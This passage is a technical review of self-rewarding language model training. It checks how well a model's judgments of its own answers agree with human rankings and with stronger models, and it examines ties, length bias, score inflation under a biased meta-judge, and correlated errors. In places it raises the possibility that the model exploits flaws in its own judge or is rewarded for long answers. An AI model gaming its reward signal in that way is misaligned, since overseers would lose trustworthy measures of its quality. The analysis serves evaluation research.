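But from the baseline to M1, judging improved with no visible change in answering. Agreement with human rankings rose by 13.6 points, while the two models were nearly tied at following instructions, winning 30.5% and 30.9% of comparisons. This doesn't refute the explanation, since better answering could still improve judging, but it weakens the idea that the two abilities rise together as one skill.

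Yuan and colleagues also did a run without the judging examples. Its judge accuracy would have been the most direct evidence of whether self-training alone can teach judging, but they published only its win rates, which improved over the rounds but lagged far behind those of the main series.

The rise in agreement could reflect a growing preference for long answers rather than better judgment. The average answer grew from 1,092 characters for M1 to 1,552 for M2 and 2,552 for M3, and Yuan and colleagues note that this may have contributed to the later models' higher win rates. A judge that increasingly favoured long answers would produce such growth, and it would also agree more often with the volunteers if they shared the preference. The paper doesn't report how often a rule that always picks the longer answer would agree with the volunteers, so readers can't compare that rule with the 81.7%.

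The researchers acknowledge that they ran the experiment in a single setting, and they leave open whether the model can exploit flaws in its own judging. They trained a fourth model for the peer-reviewed version of the paper. The first three models had win rates of 9.94%, 15.38% and 20.44% against GPT-4 Turbo, and the fourth reached 22.97%, so the last round's gain was half that of the round before. The researchers report judge accuracy only through the third model, M3. When *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* repeated the test with Llama 3 8B, agreement with human rankings did not keep rising in later rounds.

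### Human-written answers and the model's own

Yuan and colleagues print one judging example, with a human-written answer like those in the test set, and one preference pair of M1's own answers. In the judging example, a volunteer answers "Who are you?" by claiming to be an enthusiastic human pretending to be an assistant, and the evaluation gives this 1 point out of 5. In the preference pair, both answers to a request for smartphone photography tips are numbered lists of the same eight tips in nearly the same order, and the clearest difference is that the winner ends with a short summary. A judge could be very good at spotting failures like the volunteer's answer and still have almost no basis for choosing between two answers this similar.

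A breakdown of the 81.7% by difficulty would show whether the judge improved on close pairs. *J-Zero* (2026) reports such a breakdown for a different loop, which also adapts the judge. On a fixed benchmark, that judge's average accuracy rose by only 1.34 points, but its accuracy rose by 4.77 points on hard pairs and fell by 0.74 on easy ones.

The sizes of the 2024 training sets give an indirect hint about how well the judge scored the model's own answers. In the first round, about 5,000 prompts yielded 3,964 preference pairs, or 79%. In the second, about 15,000 prompts yielded 6,942, or 46%. The loop discards ties, so M2 may have given all four answers the same score far more often than M1 did. Other steps, such as filtering out near-duplicate prompts, may explain some of the loss, and Yuan and colleagues don't account for the missing prompts. But if ties were the main cause, M2 distinguished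 between its own answers less often than M1 did, even though its agreement with people on human-written answers went up.

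## Later tests against human labels

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* tracked the model's agreement with human labels over only two rounds of self-training. Later in 2024, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* repeated the test with a smaller model over four rounds. Agreement peaked in the second round, then fell to roughly where it had started.

### How a meta-judge trains the judge

The researchers first trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the judging examples that Yuan and colleagues had made. They then ran two series of four rounds, one of them with plain self-rewarding training. In the other, the model also acted as a meta-judge, comparing two of its own judgments of the same answer to pick the more accurate one.

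For each prompt, the researchers took the answer whose eleven scores varied most, since the judge seemed least certain about it. The meta-judge read the question, the answer, the rubric and two of the judgments, and named a winner. It saw every pair of judgments in both orders, and a win from the position it tended to favour counted for less. For example, if the judgment shown first won 70% of all comparisons, a win from first place counted 0.3 and a win from second place 0.7. The researchers then gave each judgment $m$ a rating $\varepsilon_m$, choosing the ratings so that

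$$P(m\text{ beats }n)=\frac{e^{\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n}}{1+e^{\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n}}$$

fitted the weighted wins as closely as possible, much as Elo ratings do for chess players. The judgments with the highest and lowest ratings became a preference pair, and DPO trained the model to write judgments more like the first.

This procedure uses no outside information. The meta-judge has the same weights and rubric as the judge, so it may catch an occasional error but is unlikely to catch one that the model makes every time.

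The model trained on its judgments only in rounds one and two. In rounds three and four, it trained only on its answers, as the plain series did throughout. By the second round, the meta-judge picked the judgment shown first in 68% of comparisons, up from 44%, and in 88% of those where both judgments gave the same score. The researchers say this bias hindered further improvement in round three.

The researchers also tuned length control separately for each series. Both series used a rule that picks a shorter answer as the winner when scores are close. The rule was off until round four in the plain series, but in the meta-judge series it was on from round two and stronger. A gap between the series therefore isn't purely an effect of the meta-judge.

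### Four rounds against human rankings

The test set was the 190-prompt split of Open Assistant, and the judge ranked the answers by their average scores, as it did in training.

| Model | Agreement | Agreement without ties | Spearman's coefficient | Ties (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 62.81% | 64.18% | 0.315 | 10% |
| After judging examples | 63.20% | 64.59% | 0.321 | 10% |
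| Plain, round 1 | 63.04% | 65.04% | 0.298 | 13% |
| Plain, round 2 | 64.14% | 67.17% | 0.347 | 18% |
| Plain, round 3 | 60.23% | 61.63% | 0.251 | 12% |
| Plain, round 4 | 61.48% | 62.22% | 0.283 | 6% |
| Meta-judge, round 1 | 57.73% | 61.98% | 0.210 | 35% |
| Meta-judge, round 2 | 66.64% | 68.33% | 0.382 | 9% |
| Meta-judge, round 3 | 63.35% | 65.24% | 0.329 | 12% |
| Meta-judge, round 4 | 62.96% | 64.82% | 0.326 | 13% |

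The last column isn't in the paper. It can be calculated from the two agreement figures if a tie counts as half an agreement, which is the paper's stated rule for its comparison with GPT-4.

The judging examples added only 0.4 points for Llama 3 8B Instruct, compared with 13.6 for Llama 2 70B. The Llama 3 model had already been through extensive instruction training, so it may have had less to learn from them.

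After four rounds, agreement had fallen from 63.20% by 1.7 points in the plain series and by 0.2 points in the meta-judge series. The meta-judge series was well behind in round one but ahead in rounds two, three and four. Averaged over the four rounds, agreement was 62.2% without the meta-judge and 62.7% with it.

Most of these movements are too small to distinguish from chance. With 580 answers spread over 190 prompts, there are at least 600 pairs, so the standard error is about 2.0 points for each agreement figure and about 2.8 for the difference between two. The meta-judge series rose 3.8 points from the original model to round two (1.4 standard errors) and fell 3.7 points from round two to round four (1.3 standard errors). The plain series fell 3.9 points from round two to round three (1.4 standard errors). Even a paired test that ignored clustering by prompt would find the meta-judge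 series' rise or fall significant only if fewer than about 130 of the 600 verdicts had changed, and the researchers don't publish how many did.

The only large change in agreement is a rise of 8.9 points, or 3.2 standard errors, between the first two rounds with the meta-judge. Much of it seems to come from a drop in ties. If the estimate in the table is right, the round-one judge gave equal scores to about a third of the pairs, and the round-two judge to fewer than a tenth. On the pairs that each judge did order, agreement rose by 6.4 points, or about two standard errors. The second round therefore made the judge much more likely to give two answers different scores, and perhaps also better at ordering them.

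### Why agreement fell after round two

The researchers attribute the late fall to a distribution shift, meaning that the model's answers had drifted away from the human-written answers in the test. If so, the judge may still have been good at judging the kind of answer the model now wrote. Consistent with this, the meta-judge series' agreement with GPT-4 on model-written answers rose slightly from round two to round four, while its agreement with people fell. The timing fits this explanation less well, because the model was trained to judge its own answers only in rounds one and two, and its agreement with people was highest straight after that training.

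Judge training stopped after round two, which might instead explain why the judge got worse. But the plain series, which had no judge training, also peaked in round two, and it fell slightly more in round three than the meta-judge series did (3.9 points against 3.3). The end of judge training would therefore explain the meta-judge series' decline only if the two series fell for different reasons.

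The two series may also have peaked in the same round by chance, since two unrelated series of four equally good judges would do so one time in four. A third series that continued judge training through round four, while keeping the meta-judge's position bias under control, would have tested the rival explanation directly, but the researchers did not run one.

The results count against the idea that a model becomes a better judge simply by getting better at following instructions. Over the four rounds, the model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, which adjusts for the advantage of longer answers, rose from 22.9% to 35.5% in the plain series and to 39.4% with the meta-judge. Its agreement with human rankings ended within two points of where it began in both series. However, the agreement figures are uncertain enough that a gain of three points, like the one reported for Llama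 2 70B, could have gone undetected.

### A larger test before and after training

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) compared a self-judge with human labels on 15,000 pairs, about 25 times as many. It measured the judge's accuracy only before and after training, so it can't show how that accuracy changed in between.

The model was a small version of Gemma 4 with 4.5 billion effective parameters. The researchers took 156 moral dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic solver to check that no action could fulfil both conflicting duties. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical standpoint, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders, and reinforcement learning rewarded the arguments that won. Because the judge shared its weights with the model in training, it changed at each of the 48 training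 steps rather than once a round.

The test pairs came from a public collection of human-written arguments on 15 topics. Each argument had a crowd score, which was the weighted share of raters who judged it favourably. The argument with the higher score in each pair counted as the human choice. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted the pair as decided if it chose the same argument both times and as undecided otherwise.

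| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Decided | 66.5% | 52.7% |
| Undecided, choice changed with the order | 29.9% | 38.5% |
| Undecided, judge called a tie | 3.6% | 8.8% |
| Correct on the 6,433 pairs decided both times | 82.4% | 82.2% |

On the pairs that the judge decided both before and after training, the change was −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +0.1), which rules out a change of one point or more on those pairs. But the judge decided far fewer pairs after training.

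Based on the published figures, the judge decided about 9,975 pairs before training and got 78.5% of them right. After training, it no longer decided about 3,540 of those pairs. They were harder than average, but it had been right on about 71% of them, much better than guessing.

Whether accuracy held therefore depends on how we count undecided pairs. If each one earns half credit, accuracy over all 15,000 pairs was 69.0% before training. After training it was at most 68.7%, which assumes the judge was right on every pair it newly decided. If it was right on 71% of them, accuracy was about 66%. The harm to the training loop is mainly lost information, because the loop treats an undecided pair as a tie instead of guessing a winner.

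Although training made the model less consistent at judging, it made the model's own decisions more consistent. When the researchers swapped the order of the options in ambiguous moral scenarios, the model changed its choice in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% afterwards.

This test used human-written text, as the Open Assistant tests did, but there is direct evidence that the model judges its own text differently. The judge gave an overall verdict and separate verdicts on logic, rhetoric and dialectic (how well an argument helps to resolve the issue). On human-written arguments, the overall verdict matched the rhetoric verdict most often, but on the model's own arguments it followed dialectic most closely and rhetoric least. Accuracy on human writing therefore doesn't show which qualities the training loop rewards. No person rated the model's own arguments. The researchers trained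 each configuration only once, so the narrow confidence interval covers chance in the choice of pairs but not variation between training runs.

### How close pairs lower accuracy

Accuracy also depended heavily on the difficulty of the pairs. Before training, the judge was right on 55.0% of the near-ties that it decided, where the two crowd scores differed by 0.25 or less, and on 93.3% of the clear pairs, where they differed by more than 0.75. A Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters did only slightly better, at 57.1% and 95.0%.

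Accuracy on near-ties is low partly because the labels for those pairs are unreliable. When two arguments have almost the same crowd score, another group of raters could easily have ranked them in the opposite order, so even an excellent judge would often disagree with the label.

Suppose the judge decides a mixture of near-ties and clear pairs, with nothing in between. If $s$ is the share of near-ties, its accuracy in percent is

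$$55.0\,s+93.3\,(1-s)=93.3-38.3\,s.$$

Accuracy falls by 3.8 points for each 10-point increase in the share of near-ties. The table shows the result for this judge and for a hypothetical one that gets 65% of near-ties right.

| Share of near-ties | Same judge | Judge 10 points better on near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.6% | 87.6% |
| 40% | 78.0% | 82.0% |
| 60% | 70.3% | 76.3% |

If near-ties grow from 20% to 60% of the pairs, the accuracy of a judge whose skill hasn't changed falls from about 86% to 70%. Even if the judge improves by 10 points on near-ties, its accuracy still falls to 76%. On a fixed test set with 20% near-ties, the same improvement would add only two points, too few for a test with 190 prompts to detect reliably. A self-judge's training labels can therefore become less accurate even as its judgment improves, and a fixed test may not reveal either change.

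Leaving a pair undecided when the judge's choice changes with the order helps a little, because it removes 35.1% of near-ties but only 22.7% of clear pairs. If 20% and 60% are shares of all pairs, including the undecided ones, accuracy on the remaining pairs falls from about 87% to 72%.

There is evidence that the winning and losing answers in each pair become more alike during self-rewarding training. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of unmodified self-rewarding training on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score both answers. The gap between the scores shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two answers became more similar.

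The shrinking gap has other possible causes. The maximum score was five points, so the gap could have shrunk because both answers improved and neared that maximum. The self-judge also picked the winners and losers, so if it had become worse at picking them, the gap would have shrunk even if the answers were as varied as before. The growing similarity of the representations suggests that the answers did converge, but it doesn't rule out that the judge also became worse.

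In another version of the loop, the researchers also sampled answers from the initial model and used its lowest-scoring answer as the loser whenever that answer scored below the current model's worst. This kept the scores within a pair further apart. After four rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 25.7%, compared with 19.9% for the plain loop, which fits the idea that closely scored pairs were limiting the plain loop's improvement.

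Close pairs also have less effect on training, whether their labels are right or wrong. DPO changes the model in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l),$$

which raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that the size of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the model's representations of the two answers. If the answers are nearly identical, the two terms almost cancel. A wrong label on such a pair therefore does less harm than one on a clear pair. But if the judge settles near-ties by a consistent bias, the small changes can still add up.

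### Few studies use human labels in every round

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, both from 2024, appear to be the only published studies that track how well a model trained on its own judgments agrees with human rankings from round to round. Neither study had people label the answers the model produced in each round.

The closest later study is *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its judge compares two candidate steps in a mathematical solution, and the researchers tested it on 500 such pairs after each round. The labels came from people only indirectly. The researchers trained a reward model on a public set of human judgments of solution steps, used it to rank the candidates, and kept the pairs that OpenAI's o1 ranked the same way.

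| Judge accuracy | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with three examples in the prompt | 57.2% | 73.4% |
| After judging examples | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Round 1 | 91.6% | 95.8% |
| Round 2 | 92.0% | 95.2% |
| Round 3 | 92.2% | 95.6% |

As with Llama 2 70B, most of the gain came from the judging examples. The later figures are better read as flat, since the largest change after the judging examples is 1.2 points, or six pairs out of 500, which is about one standard error of a single figure. Zhang and colleagues instead see a slight decline, followed by a recovery as the models got better at mathematics. The test may also contain few close pairs, because the researchers removed those on which the reward model and o1 disagreed. In their only direct comparison with people, they tested GPT-4o instead of the self-judge. GPT-4o agreed with human evaluators 88% of the time when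 it compared steps, but only 32% when it scored whole solutions.

Human checks in other studies are smaller. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), which trains a judge of answers about images, includes a blind manual review of 20 examples. The reviewers preferred the reasoning from later rounds in 55% of cases and the reasoning from early rounds in 10%. They compared the quality of the explanations rather than checking the verdicts against human labels. Other recent studies use a stronger model as the reference, such as Claude Opus 4.8 in *J-Zero* and Kimi K2.5 in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

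Such tests are rare, perhaps partly because they need so many human labels. If a judge agrees with human labels about 63% of the time, a test needs roughly 4,000 independent pairs per round to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point change at the 5% significance level. About 1,700 pairs are enough if the judge sees the same pairs each round and changes one verdict in five. But the model's answers change from round to round, so testing it on its current answers would need the full 4,000. With three annotators per pair, four rounds would take about 48,000 human judgments.

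## Agreement with a stronger model's verdicts

Human labels for a model's own answers are scarce and expensive, so researchers often use a stronger model's verdicts instead. This measures how often the two models agree, which can differ from how often the model judges its own answers correctly.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* used GPT-4, which its researchers regarded as the strongest judge available in 2024. They ran two tests on every judge in both the plain self-rewarding series and the series with a meta-judge.

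### Fixed pairs and self-chosen pairs

Both tests use answers that Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote before any of this training, to prompts outside the training set.

For the fixed pairs, the model wrote two answers to each prompt. GPT-4 compared them in both orders, and the researchers kept the 170 pairs where it chose the same answer both times. Each judge then scored both answers as in training, and the answer with the higher average score counted as its choice.

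For the self-chosen pairs, the model wrote seven answers to each prompt, and the judge being tested scored them. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, much as the training loop does, and GPT-4 then compared the two. Agreement on these pairs estimates how often GPT-4 would have preferred the same answer as the training label.

| Judge | Fixed pairs | Fixed, without ties | Self-chosen pairs | Self-chosen, without ties |
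|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 55.95% | 56.49% | 55.80% | 61.03% |
| After judging examples | 51.48% | 51.79% | 61.66% | 73.51% |
| Plain, round 1 | 56.54% | 57.97% | 55.17% | 59.59% |
| Plain, round 2 | 52.67% | 53.43% | 54.89% | 60.00% |
| Plain, round 3 | 55.65% | 55.90% | 61.13% | 72.68% |
| Plain, round 4 | 52.97% | 53.12% | 64.44% | 78.42% |
| Meta-judge, round 1 | 56.54% | 57.23% | 60.06% | 68.75% |
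| Meta-judge, round 2 | 55.05% | 56.58% | 61.57% | 72.34% |
| Meta-judge, round 3 | 58.63% | 61.24% | 63.43% | 76.80% |
| Meta-judge, round 4 | 57.44% | 59.54% | 64.50% | 79.33% |

The researchers conclude that training the judge brought its verdicts much closer to GPT-4's. With ties excluded, the models trained with a meta-judge agreed with GPT-4 more often than those trained without one, by up to 6.4 points on fixed pairs and 12.3 points on self-chosen pairs.

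The fixed-pair results are too uncertain to support that conclusion. All ten percentages in the first column are consistent with a total of 168 pairs. Counting a tie as half, the judges agreed with the stronger model on 86.5 to 98.5 of those pairs, while guessing would average 84. Each percentage has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two has a standard error of about 5, so the widest gap in the column is only about 1.5 standard errors. Only the judges from rounds three and four of the meta-judge series beat guessing by more than two standard errors.

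The trend on fixed pairs also depends on which model is the baseline. Compared with the original Llama model, the plain series ended 3.0 points lower and the meta-judge series 1.5 points higher. Self-training began from a model already trained on the judging examples, and both series ended above that model, the plain series by 1.5 points and the meta-judge series by 6.0.

On self-chosen pairs, the model trained on its own judgments led by 12.3 points in round two, when the plain series, which had no such training, was near its lowest. By round four the lead had shrunk to 0.9 points without ties and 0.06 points with them.

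The plain series fell 6.5 points to 55.17% in round one, then rose to 64.44% by round four. Over all four rounds, each series gained about 2.8 points. The paper doesn't report the number of self-chosen pairs. If there were 300, the standard error of a difference would also be about 2.8 points, so the net gain could easily be chance.

Results on the two tests can also move in opposite directions. The judging examples lowered agreement on fixed pairs from 55.95% to 51.48% and raised it on self-chosen pairs from 55.80% to 61.66%. In round four of the plain series, agreement fell 2.7 points on fixed pairs and rose 3.3 points on self-chosen pairs. The falls are small enough to be due to chance, but there is also a reason to expect the two tests to give different results.

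### A judge that chooses its own test

When the judge chooses its own pairs, it only has to order the two answers it rates furthest apart, so the test is easier than one on randomly drawn pairs.

Suppose the judge's scores and GPT-4's opinions of the same answers both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.19. The judge then agrees with GPT-4 on 56% of random pairs. If each pair instead consists of the answers the judge scored highest and lowest out of seven, it agrees on 64%, although its skill is the same.

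This effect alone doesn't explain the plain series' result in round four. With ties excluded, the judge in that round agreed with GPT-4 on 53% of fixed pairs and 78% of self-chosen pairs. Under the same assumptions, 53% agreement on random pairs would correspond to only about 57% on self-chosen ones. The fixed-pair figure may be too low by chance, or the judge may have learned to recognise bad answers without learning to rank ordinary ones.

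For example, suppose that one answer in ten is clearly bad, perhaps because it breaks off or misses the question, and that the judge always detects bad answers but otherwise guesses. Two random answers include exactly one bad one 18% of the time, so the judge gets $0.18+0.82\times0.5=59\%$ of random pairs right. A set of seven includes at least one bad answer 52% of the time, and the judge puts a bad one last, so it gets $0.52+0.48\times0.5=76\%$ of self-chosen pairs right. Once training has removed the bad answers, the same judge would guess on every pair and be right half the time.

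When each judge chooses the pairs of answers it is scored on, the pairs also change from judge to judge. A later judge could then score higher because it orders answers better or because it picks pairs that are easier to order.

The ties offer some evidence that the pairs did not become easier. By the same calculation as for the human-ranked answers, ties made up 46% to 51% of self-chosen pairs for all ten judges. A self-judge would seldom give seven answers identical averages, so most of these ties probably come from GPT-4 changing its choice when the answers swapped places. GPT-4 should have done this less often if later judges had picked pairs with more obvious differences, but apparently it didn't. This makes it more likely that the later judges ordered their chosen pairs more as GPT-4 would.

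The many ties also limit what the test can show about the training labels. Even in round four of the meta-judge series, GPT-4 agreed with the self-judge's choice on only about 39% of pairs, disagreed on about 10%, and had the rest as ties.

Nor are these exactly the pairs that the loop trained on. The length rule in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* looks for the winner among all answers with scores between

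$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max}+\rho\,S_{\min}\quad\text{and}\quad S_{\max},$$

and takes the shortest. $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for the prompt, and $\rho$ sets the width of the band. The loser is the longest answer in a similar band at the bottom. In the last round with the meta-judge, $\rho$ was 0.4. If scores ran from 4 to 5, any answer above 4.6 could therefore win and any answer below 4.4 could lose. The two answers could be much closer in score than the pair in the test, and labels on closer pairs are less reliable.

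### Rising scores and a biased meta-judge

Training the judge also inflated its scores. When successive judges scored the same set of answers from the original model, the mean score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds of judge training.

The meta-judge appears to have caused it. When two judgments of the same answer gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the one with the higher score in 63.04% of cases in round one and 97.68% in round two. The winning judgments became training examples, so the judge learned to give higher scores. Even if an answer deserved a 3 and most judgments gave it a 3, a single judgment of 5 would usually have won.

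By round two, the meta-judge chose almost entirely by which score was higher, or by position when the scores were equal. Its position bias also grew when the scores differed, as the share of wins from first place rose from 41% to 56%. Neither pattern has anything to do with whether a judgment is accurate. Silva and colleagues list shared model biases among the unsolved problems of meta-judging.

Because no score can exceed 5, rising scores push answers that used to be apart together near the top. If every answer's score rose by the same amount, the order would stay the same and the rise would do no harm. If a judge gives one answer a 5 in 98% of scorings and another a 5 in 95%, and otherwise gives a 4, their averages over eleven scorings each will be equal about half the time, even though the judge slightly favours the better answer. The loop discards tied pairs, and when averages are nearly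 equal, random variation in a single scoring can decide the winner.

The researchers point out that the judge partly compensated for this. After judge training, it began to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric allows only whole points. They argue that these fractions helped it separate answers of different quality.

The ties on fixed pairs, calculated as before, must come from the self-judge, because GPT-4 had picked a winner in every pair. They suggest that the fractions did not offset the crowding.

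| Ties among 168 fixed pairs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30 | 37 | 7 | 8 |
| Meta-judge | 16 | 39 | 39 | 37 |

Before self-training, the model rated 29 pairs as ties. With the meta-judge, ties more than doubled between rounds one and two and then stayed high. On human-written answers, ties fell sharply between the same two rounds, perhaps because those answers vary more in quality and fewer score near 5.

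In round four, however, the plain judge had fewer ties but agreed with GPT-4 on a smaller share of the pairs it ranked. It ranked 160 of the fixed pairs and matched GPT-4 on 85 (53%), while the judge trained with the meta-judge ranked 131 and matched GPT-4 on 78 (60%). The plain judge therefore had 7 more agreements with GPT-4 and 22 more disagreements.

Scores can cluster even when a model isn't judging its own outputs. *GRRM* (2026), a study of machine translation, reports that models scoring answers one at a time often give the maximum score, which erases the differences that training needs. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), which uses rubric scores to train a model to answer medical questions, the share of exact ties rose from 2.80% in the first pass through the data to 7.73% in the third. By then, 85.2% of the ties were at the maximum score.

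*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* suggests comparing answers directly instead of scoring them, but results from other papers suggest this is only a partial remedy. When *ConRub-Med* had a judge compare tied answers in both orders, only 90 of 847 tied groups yielded usable preferences. The self-judge in *Consistency Is Not Validity* only compared answers directly, yet it left more pairs undecided after training than before.

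### When the reference model shares the judge's errors

GPT-4's verdicts are also sometimes wrong, and this affects agreement in a way that depends on which pairs it gets wrong. Let $e_s$ be the self-judge's error rate, $e_r$ the reference model's error rate, and $J$ the share of pairs on which both are wrong. If neither gives ties, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{agreement}=1-e_s-e_r+2J.$$

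Agreement can therefore rise either because the self-judge makes fewer errors or because more of its errors coincide with the reference model's. The table shows how often the two agree at different error correlations if the self-judge is wrong on 40% of pairs and the reference model on 20%. A correlation of 0 means their errors are independent.

| Error correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56% |
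| 0.07 | 59% |
| 0.17 | 63% |
| 0.56 | 78% |

The self-judge is right on 60% of pairs in every row. Raising the correlation from 0.07 to 0.17 adds about 4 points, nearly as much as the meta-judge series' lead on fixed pairs in round four.

The correlations in the table come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested eleven models as judges on pairs with reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a public test for judges. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and when one of them was wrong, another was 7.7 times as likely to be wrong as it was overall. Replacing one reference model with a panel of all three would therefore add little, since by the usual formula for correlated measurements, $3/(1+2\times0.56)$, the panel contains as much information as 1.4 independent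 judges.

Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models. The average correlation between the two groups' errors was 0.07 on RewardBench and 0.17 on a set of safety-related pairs. The small models included Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. If the errors of GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B were as weakly correlated, shared errors did little to inflate the level of their agreement. But Hossain and colleagues did not test models that had trained on their own verdicts, so their results can't rule out that the correlation rose from round to round.

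Shared errors are likely to be a bigger problem for stronger self-judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. As a self-judge approaches its reference model in ability, the two may therefore agree more often partly because they make the same mistakes.

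Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to mark the others' answers. Each judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it would have got wrong. GPT-4 could underrate a self-judge that became more accurate than it in the same way, so the self-judge's agreement with GPT-4 could fall as its accuracy rose.

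*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports similar results from comparing language-model judges with a cheaper kind of automated judge. The two kinds agreed with each other more than either agreed with the labels, and they made many of the same errors.

### Shared taste for length and style

Models that share a preference can make the same errors. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. He scored bias from −1 (always choosing prose) to 1 (always choosing markdown). He also tested pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better.

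| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. If self-training made a Llama judge choose markdown more often, its agreement with Gemini would probably rise, while its agreement with GPT-4o might fall. The choice of reference model could then determine whether the judge appeared to improve.

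GPT-4o's near-neutral scores may not apply to the older GPT-4 used in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. The researchers took GPT-4's comparison prompt from AlpacaEval, the benchmark they also used to measure win rates. AlpacaEval needs a length correction because its GPT-4 judge favours long answers, but the researchers report no such correction for their agreement figures. Their own judge also tended to favour long answers, so some of its agreement with GPT-4 may come from this shared preference. The win rates would not reveal this, since GPT-4 judges those too.

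A reference model that agrees with people on one set of answers may not agree with them on another. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a panel of models judged pairs of stories in which one story was by a reasoning model. The same method had agreed well with human annotators on earlier stories. On stories by newer models, the panel chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while people preferred it 55.2% of the time. The bias was partly associated with surface style. Self-training changes a model's style, so a reference model that was reliable in the first round could become less reliable in later rounds.

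A larger model isn't necessarily a much more accurate judge. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, the 31-billion-parameter reference matched human labels on 80.4% of the pairs it decided, compared with 78.5% for the much smaller self-judge before training. The larger model's main advantage was consistency, as it left 10.7% of pairs undecided, compared with 33.5% for the self-judge. When two judges are this close in accuracy, a disagreement between them gives little indication of which one is wrong.

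The same two judges also differed greatly in strictness when they checked whether the model's replies to people seeking advice accepted the user's framing of the situation without question. Before training, the self-judge flagged 5.2% of replies and the larger model flagged 54.3%. Their agreement on individual replies was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.08 before training and 0.10 after. But the larger model also flagged 97.2% of the replies that the self-judge flagged, so most of the disagreement came from its lower threshold for flagging a reply. Both judges found that the behaviour became more common with training, and the researchers rely only on the direction of that change.

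Using a stronger judge in the training loop doesn't guarantee better results. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports an experiment in which Starling-RM-34B, a separate reward model about four times the size of Llama 3 8B, chose the training pairs. After one round, the length-controlled win rate fell from 25.5% to 24.6%, whereas it rose to 27.9% when Llama used its own verdicts. The researchers suspect that Starling's preference for long answers was to blame.

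Hossain and colleagues recommend checking model judges against a small set of trusted labels to estimate both their accuracy and their shared errors. Three human verdicts on each of the 170 fixed pairs would have come to only 510 verdicts. Without human verdicts, GPT-4's error rate on these pairs is unknown.

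## Disagreement between rounds and within one model

Researchers can also compare a model's own judgments with each other, without human labels or a stronger model. In 2024, Wang and colleagues measured how often a judge ranked the same answers in the same order from one round to the next. In February 2025, Zhou and colleagues measured how often a model's prompted judge agreed with its implicit reward. In both studies, agreement was at or below chance under plain self-rewarding training.

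### One round against the next

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 (M0) on about 3,400 human-written examples to get M1, then produced M2 and M3 through two rounds of self-training. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the current model and its predecessor each ranked them by implicit reward, with M0 as the reference. The consistency rate is the share of the ten answer pairs that are in the same order in both rankings. Without ties it equals $(\tau+1)/2$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's tau, so two unrelated rankings have a consistency rate of about 0.5 and a tau of about 0. The researchers also counted how often both rankings had the same best and the same worst answer, since these two answers form the training pair. This would happen 5% of the time with random rankings.

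| Training | Comparison | Consistency rate | Tau | Same training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | M2 against M1 | 0.39 | −0.22 | 3% |
| Plain | M3 against M2 | 0.46 | −0.08 | 12% |
| Regularized | M2 against M1 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 19% |
| Regularized | M3 against M2 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 59% |

The regularized version is CREAM, the method that the paper proposes, which trusts the labels less when successive rankings disagree.

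In plain training, M2 reversed 61% of the pairs that M1 had ordered. Wang and colleagues expect answers of similar quality to swap places at random from round to round, but random swapping would reverse only about half the pairs. Sampling error is also unlikely to be the cause. Tau had a standard deviation of 0.41 across prompts, so even with 200 prompts the standard error of its average would be 0.03. If the 61% figure is right, M2 must have tended to prefer answers that M1 ranked low. That could happen if, for example, M1's implicit reward rose with answer length and M2's fell.

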